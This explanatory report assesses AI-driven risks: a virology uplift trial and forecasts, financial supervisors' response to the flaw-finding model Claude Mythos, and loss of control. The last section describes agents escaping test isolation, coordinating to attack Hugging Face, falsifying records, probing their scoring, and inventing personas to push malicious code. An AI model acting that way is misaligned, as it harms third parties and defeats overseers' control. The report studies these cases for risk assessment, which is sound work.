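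Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

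The results favored AI more on less demanding measures. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one core task, growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

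The trial included OpenAI's o3, which had matched top virologists on the test. Beginners had access to it for eight weeks, with no clear increase in how many finished. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, while novices often can't do either. In one task the models frequently gave incorrect information, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

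Some participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But heavier users did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the results much.

The trial gives experts a sound reason to move below 1.5%, but mainly for beginners using mid-2025 models. It does not cover trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. It also provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models. Such trials are slow to repeat. According to Righetti's post for METR, this one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was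 running. He proposes running such trials twice a year, each with several models.

### How forecasters reacted

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain.

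The same people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The definition was slightly broader than in the first survey because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The virology result had been public for months when they answered, but their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first group's before anyone knew the result. If specialists in general had accepted the conditional estimate of 1.5%, this group's median should have been close to it. The two groups were different, so the comparison can't show whether any individual abandoned an earlier answer. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again.

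Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The respondents also said how they would react if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and found a larger effect.

| Survey | Assumption | Median yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First (experts) | None | 0.3% |
| First (experts) | AI matches a top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
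| First (experts) | AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| Second, before the trial's results | None | 0.3% |
| Second, after the trial's results | None | 0.2% |
| Second | In a new trial, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Second | In a new trial, half of participants succeed at the core tasks | 1.3% |

The two surveys gave similar estimates based on practical skill. If half of the non-experts could do the work, the first group put the risk at 1.25% and the second at 1.3%. The 1.5% for the written test is harder to explain. An AI that answers questions about failed experiments might not enable half of all non-experts to make a virus, so passing the test should normally imply less risk than that ability does. The higher estimate may be justified because a model as good as a top team would also help trained people, who might use it far more effectively. But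 it seems more likely that the experts treated the test as a general sign of powerful AI and chose a number that seemed worrying enough.

But their later estimates could be too low. The second group expected the success rate with AI to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI improves on tests, and nobody yet knows whether they are making the same mistake about laboratory work. The second group also disagreed widely about the initial risk, with a quarter putting it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

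### A model that builds up the risk in steps

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) builds up the overall risk from several smaller estimates instead of asking people for it directly. The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups. It starts with the number of people at each level of scientific training, then estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

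Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose that, among all the people capable of an attack, one attempts it every 50 years on average, a chance of 2% a year. If the authorities stop three attempts out of four, and one in five of the rest starts an epidemic, the yearly risk is 2% × 1/4 × 1/5, or 0.1%. If AI made ten times as many people capable of an attack and changed nothing else, the risk would rise to 1%.

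Righetti estimates that the risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if a randomized trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a panel of experts also judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) were lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The web summary in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives those lower figures as Righetti's own conclusion.

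Expected deaths in the model rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 is ten times the 1,200 from the expert survey, even though the probability increases by less, because the death toll per epidemic is higher. Righetti estimates how many people an epidemic would actually kill, and the results imply an average of about 1.4 million. At that toll, the experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean about 17,000 extra deaths a year.

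The survey and the model give similar probabilities, but they are not independent. Righetti helped to write the survey study, and the model uses forecasting data as well as past cases and interviews. They also measure different things, because the institute's second survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks and the model excludes them. The model is most useful for showing which measurements would change the answer. If two people's estimates differ by a factor of ten, they can use it to find out whether they disagree about how many people could make a virus or how many would want to.

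The trial helps estimate one of those quantities. Novices' observed success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, whereas Righetti's scenario requires an increase of 10 points. If the true ratio were at the top of the confidence interval, though, about 17% of novices would succeed with AI, an increase of roughly 10 points. The scenario is therefore unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but the trial alone can't rule it out. Even a 10-point increase in the trial would not fully meet Righetti's condition, because the trial divided the work into separate and partly simplified tasks.

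### Evidence from newer models

Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it scored below experts on biology tests. Several models have now passed that level, so the tests no longer provide this reassurance. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, places the new model Beam among the strongest on the Virology Capabilities Test, although its developer used only the 107 questions that don't require images. The report also describes a newer test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, on which a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions chosen for their own field.

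Other tests now cover more than knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that require both biology and software skills, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In a real laboratory, a robot assembled pieces of DNA using a program that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran. Robots could eventually do some of the manual work that the novices failed at. An attacker would still need access to a robot, and companies that rent out laboratory robots can check their customers.

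AI companies have been warning about biological misuse since at least 2025. OpenAI said that year that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards with a new Claude model. Anthropic has since tested biologists with doctorates. According to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, they scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The results are evidence that AI substantially helps trained people, but the test covered only planning, and Anthropic ran it on its own model.

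For 2028, an assessor could reasonably use a range of 0.2% to 0.7%. The lower figure is the forecasters' median after the trial, and the upper is their estimate if newer models turned out to make novices five times as likely to succeed. AI help for trained biologists could push the risk higher, and no comparable laboratory trial has measured that effect. An estimate of 1.5% is therefore still worth using to test emergency plans, although the experts' original reason for it is now weaker. Repeating the trial with current models and some laboratory-trained participants would narrow the range more than another written test would.

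### Safeguards and their conditions

The first survey also asked how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. With safeguards, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, or about 12,000 fewer using Righetti's average toll.

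That forecast assumes that AI developers and governments both take precautions. Developers would have to keep their most capable models closed, so that outsiders could not copy and alter them, and make it hard for users to bypass the models' restrictions with prompts. Governments in the major economies would have to require companies that make custom DNA to check their customers and screen their orders.

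Both conditions are hard to meet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt an open model in private, beyond regulators' reach, although the most advanced models are more likely to be able to create something new. When TIME reported the survey in July 2025, the law did not require DNA companies to screen orders. An assessor should therefore treat 0.4% as an estimate of what strong policies could achieve, not as the current risk.

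Screening is useful even if AI adds little to the danger, because it also stops attackers who don't use AI. Filters inside AI models are harder to add at short notice, since recent ones probably took teams of engineers months to build. Righetti argues that developers should build and test them before a trial shows they are needed.

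## Bank supervisors and AI that finds software flaws

Bank supervisors revised their view of cyber attacks within weeks of learning about an AI model that could find flaws in widely used software, whereas forecasts of epidemic risk hardly changed after AI passed the virology test. The supervisors gave warnings and scenarios rather than probabilities, so it is harder to judge whether their concern rose by the right amount than whether it should have risen at all.

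### The Bank of England's view before Mythos

*Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out an early view of AI from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. The Committee named four concerns. Banks and insurers might base lending and pricing on AI models with a common weakness, and so misjudge the same risk together. Trading programs might take similar positions and then all sell at once. Many firms might rely on a few AI suppliers, so that one supplier's outage would stop payments at all of them. The fourth concern was cyber attacks, where the Committee expected AI to help both attackers and defenders and considered the overall effect on financial stability uncertain.

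Most of this concerned AI that financial firms choose to use. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) has the same emphasis. It is a letter of 1 April 2026 to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge and wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, although the risk could grow quickly. But an outsider with a capable model can attack a bank that uses no AI. The Bank was aware of that possibility, and a group it co-chairs had already published two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks for firms to use in their tests.

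### What the model could do

Six days after Breeden's letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models spread.

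AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, so an outside test was valuable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

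Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a modest rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since five attempts at 30% each give an 83% chance of at least one success. Against a real bank, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, and the model started with access to the network. The result therefore applies to small, poorly defended companies, and the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended ones.

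The institute also measures task horizons for cyber work, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A later version of Mythos completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in three of ten.

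Only six of the institute's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate and found that abilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two studies found different doubling times, but both are months rather than years.

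Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that public discussion often conflated. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months). Its advantage over earlier models at finding new flaws is unclear. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws in a search that large. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked by other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch still concluded that the abilities were real and that wide access to them would force companies to repair software much faster.

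### Alarm in Washington, reassurance in London

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied mainly on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday.

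The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Mythos dominated discussions at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in mid-April, where finance ministers and central bankers had expected to focus on war in the Middle East, private lending and government debt. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a body of global regulators, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us". Some European regulators and executives complained that they could not judge the threat because they had no access to the model.

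On 22 April, about a week after the Bank of England's governor had sounded worried, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group announced after a meeting that the financial industry was "prepared" for the new models. UK authorities and financial firms use the group to plan for disruptions. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) attributed the statement to an industry group, but the Bank co-chairs the group with the trade body UK Finance (Insurance Journal, 2026), so the reassurance also came from the Bank.

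The two messages may be compatible, since firms can have sound emergency plans and still face a serious threat. But "prepared" means little without a standard, such as how many days a bank takes to repair a serious flaw or how soon it can restore payments after an attack. The reassurance also looks premature because the group later advised firms, in its June guidance, that repair times might have to shrink from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

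The Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on 15 May (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). In the text on the FCA website, the authorities judged that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, and work faster and at lower cost. They told firms to make sure that directors understand the risk, repair flaws faster, watch their suppliers' software and consider whether they have suitable insurance. They warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become "progressively more exposed". Although their assessment of the threat had changed, they noted at the end that the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations.

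The Financial Policy Committee had earlier called the overall effect uncertain, but by July it judged that rapid progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber attacks and operational failures, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). On 31 July, the European Union's three financial supervisory authorities called for a consistent approach to the same risks, according to ESMA (2026), one of the three.

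### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

AI that makes software flaws easier to find should make attacks more frequent, because finding and exploiting a serious flaw used to require scarce experts. The effect on the total is limited because most data breaches begin in other ways. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) cites an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon in which 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. If AI doubled the number of those breaches and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 31%.

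Shared software and suppliers make the consequences worse. Suppose ten banks run separate payment systems, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing its system for a day. That gives an average of 0.2 bank outages a year, nearly always affecting one bank at a time, and customers can pay from an account elsewhere. If all ten banks instead use one supplier with the same 2% chance of failure, the average is still 0.2 bank outages a year, but all ten banks lose their payment systems on the same day. Wages and bills go unpaid across the country, and people may start to doubt whether their money is safe.

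Whether attackers or defenders come out ahead depends largely on how fast firms repair flaws. The average number of known but unrepaired flaws is

open flaws = new flaws per day × average days to repair

If a bank's suppliers report 100 serious flaws a month and its staff take 21 days to repair each one, about 70 flaws are open at any time. Epoch counted serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations and found that the number in May was 3.6 times the 2025 average. If reports from the bank's suppliers rose by the same factor, about 250 flaws would be open at once. Staff would have to cut the repair time to about six days to get back to 70, which is consistent with the advice to go from weeks to days.

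Repairing software faster also carries a risk, because a faulty repair can itself cause an outage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services around the world, though no attacker was involved. If one repair in a thousand causes an outage, a bank that makes 100 repairs a month will have about one such outage a year. If it makes 3.6 times as many repairs, it will have more than four, and hurried testing could also raise the error rate. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee includes the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. The committee expects more disruption of this kind whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage.

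The Committee described three ways the contest might go.

| Scenario | AI and attackers | Firms | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attack abilities improve and spread slowly | Adapt quickly | Constant repairs strain staff and cause some outages |
| Middle case | AI improves but cannot reliably beat strong defences | Large firms adapt, while smaller firms and suppliers lag | Failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms |
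| Worst case | Abilities improve fast and soon reach criminals | Adapt too slowly | Unrepaired flaws pile up, and an attack disrupts payments and trading |

Extra capital would do little in the worst case. Regulators already make banks hold some capital against cyber attacks and similar events. That capital can absorb a financial loss, but it can't restart a payment system. The Committee therefore asked whether the most important services need stronger means of recovery. A bank might have to rebuild its systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or keep a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service.

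### The case that defenders gain more

Anthropic argues that the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it invaluable for finding and repairing flaws. A program's owner can remove a flaw for good, so that attackers can't use it later. Early results support part of this argument. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. The Bank accepts that defenders may find the best models easier to use than attackers do for now, because developers restrict access and heavy use is expensive. The curl result is also encouraging, because it suggests that a thorough search can leave few serious flaws for the next model to find.

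The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limits progress. By that date Mythos had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them (about 7%) to the people who maintain it. Someone still has to check the rest, some of which will be false alarms.

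Defenders also have limited time. The Bank cites evidence that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, attackers would have an open model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. They could get access sooner by stealing a model or bypassing its safeguards.

Large software companies will probably gain more than attackers, because they control their own code and can search it for flaws first. Banks are in a weaker position. They run old systems alongside software from many suppliers, and if a supplier no longer supports a product, there may be nobody to fix its flaws. Small banks depend even more on outside suppliers and have fewer specialists. For the financial system as a whole, a dangerous few years followed by better security is more plausible than a lasting advantage for either attackers or defenders.

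### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

AI-based defence adds to the problem of shared suppliers that the Bank identified in 2025, because most banks may come to use models from the same few companies to find and repair flaws.

Anthropic decided which organisations could test their software with Mythos, and CMS reports that the White House asked the company not to distribute it more widely. A bank in Frankfurt could therefore be less secure than one in New York because of decisions made by an American company and the American government. Anthropic later offered access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened a scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

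Since 2023, UK law has allowed regulators to oversee "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury must first designate them, and Breeden's letter confirmed that it had designated none. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. In July the Financial Policy Committee was still stressing the need to put the scheme into operation.

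Reliance on the same models could also affect markets. The Bank is working with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on Project Logos, in which central banks observe how AI agents behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market. In its research on trading agents, the Bank is studying whether they would copy one another and so make a crash worse. Breeden's letter mentions this research, so it began before Mythos. Trading firms still use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and monitoring, which gives supervisors some time to study the problem. A simulation can reveal conditions in which agents sell together, but it can't establish how often real firms, with their own data and limits on losses, would meet those conditions.

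### Later models and OpenAI's "Critical" level

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, according to Epoch. A larger change came from OpenAI, which classifies its models' cyber abilities under safety rules called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a "High" model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.

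OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, when it did so for GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The designation bears on a question that the AI Security Institute's spring tests left open, whether AI can defeat strong defences. AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The Bank's middle scenario assumes that AI can't reliably beat well-defended targets. That assumption now looks doubtful for the best models, though it may still hold for the models that criminals can use. OpenAI made the designation itself, and its threshold doesn't measure how much damage attackers will do. But supervisors should no longer assume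 that AI will fail against a well-run bank. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about who gets access to such models and how fast firms fix flaws.

### Why supervisors moved so quickly

The evidence concerned software that banks use. The maintainers of OpenBSD and the video software repaired the flaws Mythos had found, so nobody had to argue about whether a test score would carry over to the real world. In biology, that question remained open after the virology test.

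Supervisors also had the authority to act. They could already require banks to prepare for disruption, they had a standing group in which to meet the industry, and they could tell firms to repair flaws faster without a new law. Progress was slower where they lacked such authority. For example, the Treasury was slow to designate critical suppliers, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in April that no adequate system of governance existed for the AI models themselves.

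In a Bank survey carried out before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents named cyber attacks among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. Because this worry already existed, supervisors could raise their assessment of the risk after the news without admitting that they had overlooked a whole category of harm. An agency whose list of risks has no place for AI would find that much harder.

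Supervisors were right to raise their estimate of the risk. By July they had independent tests, thousands of flaws found in common software and a credible account of how one failure could spread. They did not have a measured rate of successful AI-assisted attacks on well-defended banks, so the size of the increase is still a matter of judgement. The AI Security Institute plans tests with active defenders, which would help. Supervisors could also ask banks to report each month how many days they take to repair serious flaws and how often a repair causes an outage. If repair times don't fall while reports of new flaws keep rising, the system is moving towards the Bank's worst case, and supervisors would know that before a major attack.

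## Loss of control after the incidents of 2026

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is difficult or impossible. Unlike the epidemics and bank attacks in the earlier estimates, it can happen without anyone using AI to do harm. In the worst case, AI systems would permanently take power from people. That has never happened, so for decades people could assess it only by argument. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

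A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, they would become a significant danger. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wrote that there was not yet hard evidence that humans could lose control of AI. By the end of July, AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into at least four real organisations during tests.

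### The argument in four steps

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that AI companies are trying to build agents that plan and act by themselves to reach goals in almost any kind of work. They accept the objection that very capable AI need not be an agent, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains evidence and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. But a safer design reduces the risk only if companies choose it, and they are competing to sell agents.

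Training may give an agent a goal nobody intended. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, and the measure may miss what they care about. In one experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. A model may also behave well in every test because its goal happens to match the developers' wishes there, and then behave differently in situations the tests did not cover. Critics can reply that these are ordinary defects, which developers find and repair, but Paul Christiano, who helped invent a key training method behind ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's AI agency, doubts that the repairs are reliable. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

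Another argument is that resisting correction helps with almost any goal. An agent can't finish a task after someone has switched it off, and money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for most purposes. An agent might therefore protect itself and gather resources even if its goal is harmless. This reasoning fits an agent that has lasting goals and plans far ahead. An agent whose work ends in an hour gains little by surviving until the next day, and developers can reward it for stopping when told. But this objection weakens as companies give agents longer tasks.

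Finally, the agent would have to overcome people who own the power stations and can disconnect the computers. The ability to disconnect them is a strong defence, but it weakens if companies and armies come to depend on AI for daily work, or if copies of a system run on many machines that no single person can switch off.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probability that all four happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. Someone who gives each step 80% gets 41% overall, while someone who gives each step 30% gets 0.8%, about 50 times lower. Until recently, there was little evidence that could narrow this disagreement.

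The four steps describe AI that actively undermines control. Even if no AI has unintended goals, people could also lose control passively if they stop supervising decisions that are too fast or complex to follow, or that they trust too readily.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked on its own task and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

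The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal research model was mainly responsible, and the attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, 11 days after they had set up the message board they used for the attack. An OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

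Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

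Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some agents refused to join, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it judged the attack unauthorised, but resumed when a different agent posted a go-ahead. Agents that read one another's messages can weaken one another's restraint, so an assessor who treats each agent's restraint as an independent safeguard would underestimate the risk.

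The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them, though the tools were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. The message counts come directly from records, but the account of the motive is less certain because it depends on what agents wrote while reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced the agents' actions.

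### Breaches and attempts in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

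The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious program would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Its program ran on 15 real systems. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, though it had already scanned about 9,000 others.

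Anthropic hopes that more advanced models will behave better, but acknowledges that three incidents in three different scenarios are not a controlled comparison. The company found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That description fits how the break-ins began, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

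The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

Most of the 19 actions were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent events. The agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Mistakes in the instructions also made some tasks seem impossible within the permitted scope, but agents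 sometimes exceeded that scope even when they had what they needed to succeed within it.

These tests are good evidence of what agents can do, but they don't reliably show how often agents would do it in ordinary use. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of the AI Security Institute's runs, whereas break-ins occurred in 0.004% of Anthropic's. The institute counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful breaches, but most of this nearly 2,000-fold gap probably comes from differences in how they set up and selected their tests. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the July test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The institute says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

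Even a very low rate could produce many incidents. If agents worldwide carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in ten million led to a break-in, there would be ten break-ins a day.

### How far the incidents support the argument

The incidents best support the claim that training can instil unintended goals. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools to cheat. Training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (making AI do what people intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

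The evidence that the July agents sought self-preservation and power is mixed. They acquired far more access than their tasks required, and some worked to make the whole group more capable instead of finishing their own tasks. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. But the falsification was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not human investigators. Some agents also ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

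None of this amounts to a lasting aim to take power. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such cases "genie behavior", a fitting name for an agent that fulfils a request in ways its user never wanted. A reader of an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, likewise suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so.

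But a limited goal does not necessarily limit the harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an agent trained to maximise its reward does best by seizing control of the reward mechanism and protecting itself, if it can. Such an agent might resist people only because they could take away its reward. The July agents were already looking for ways to tamper with their scoring, though they did not plan to control it permanently.

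In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cases of cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Those cases typically involved one agent altering a test or finding an answer file. In the July attack, far more agents cooperated on longer projects and tried harder to hide what they had done. Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks such an operation could gradually bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control of AI development.

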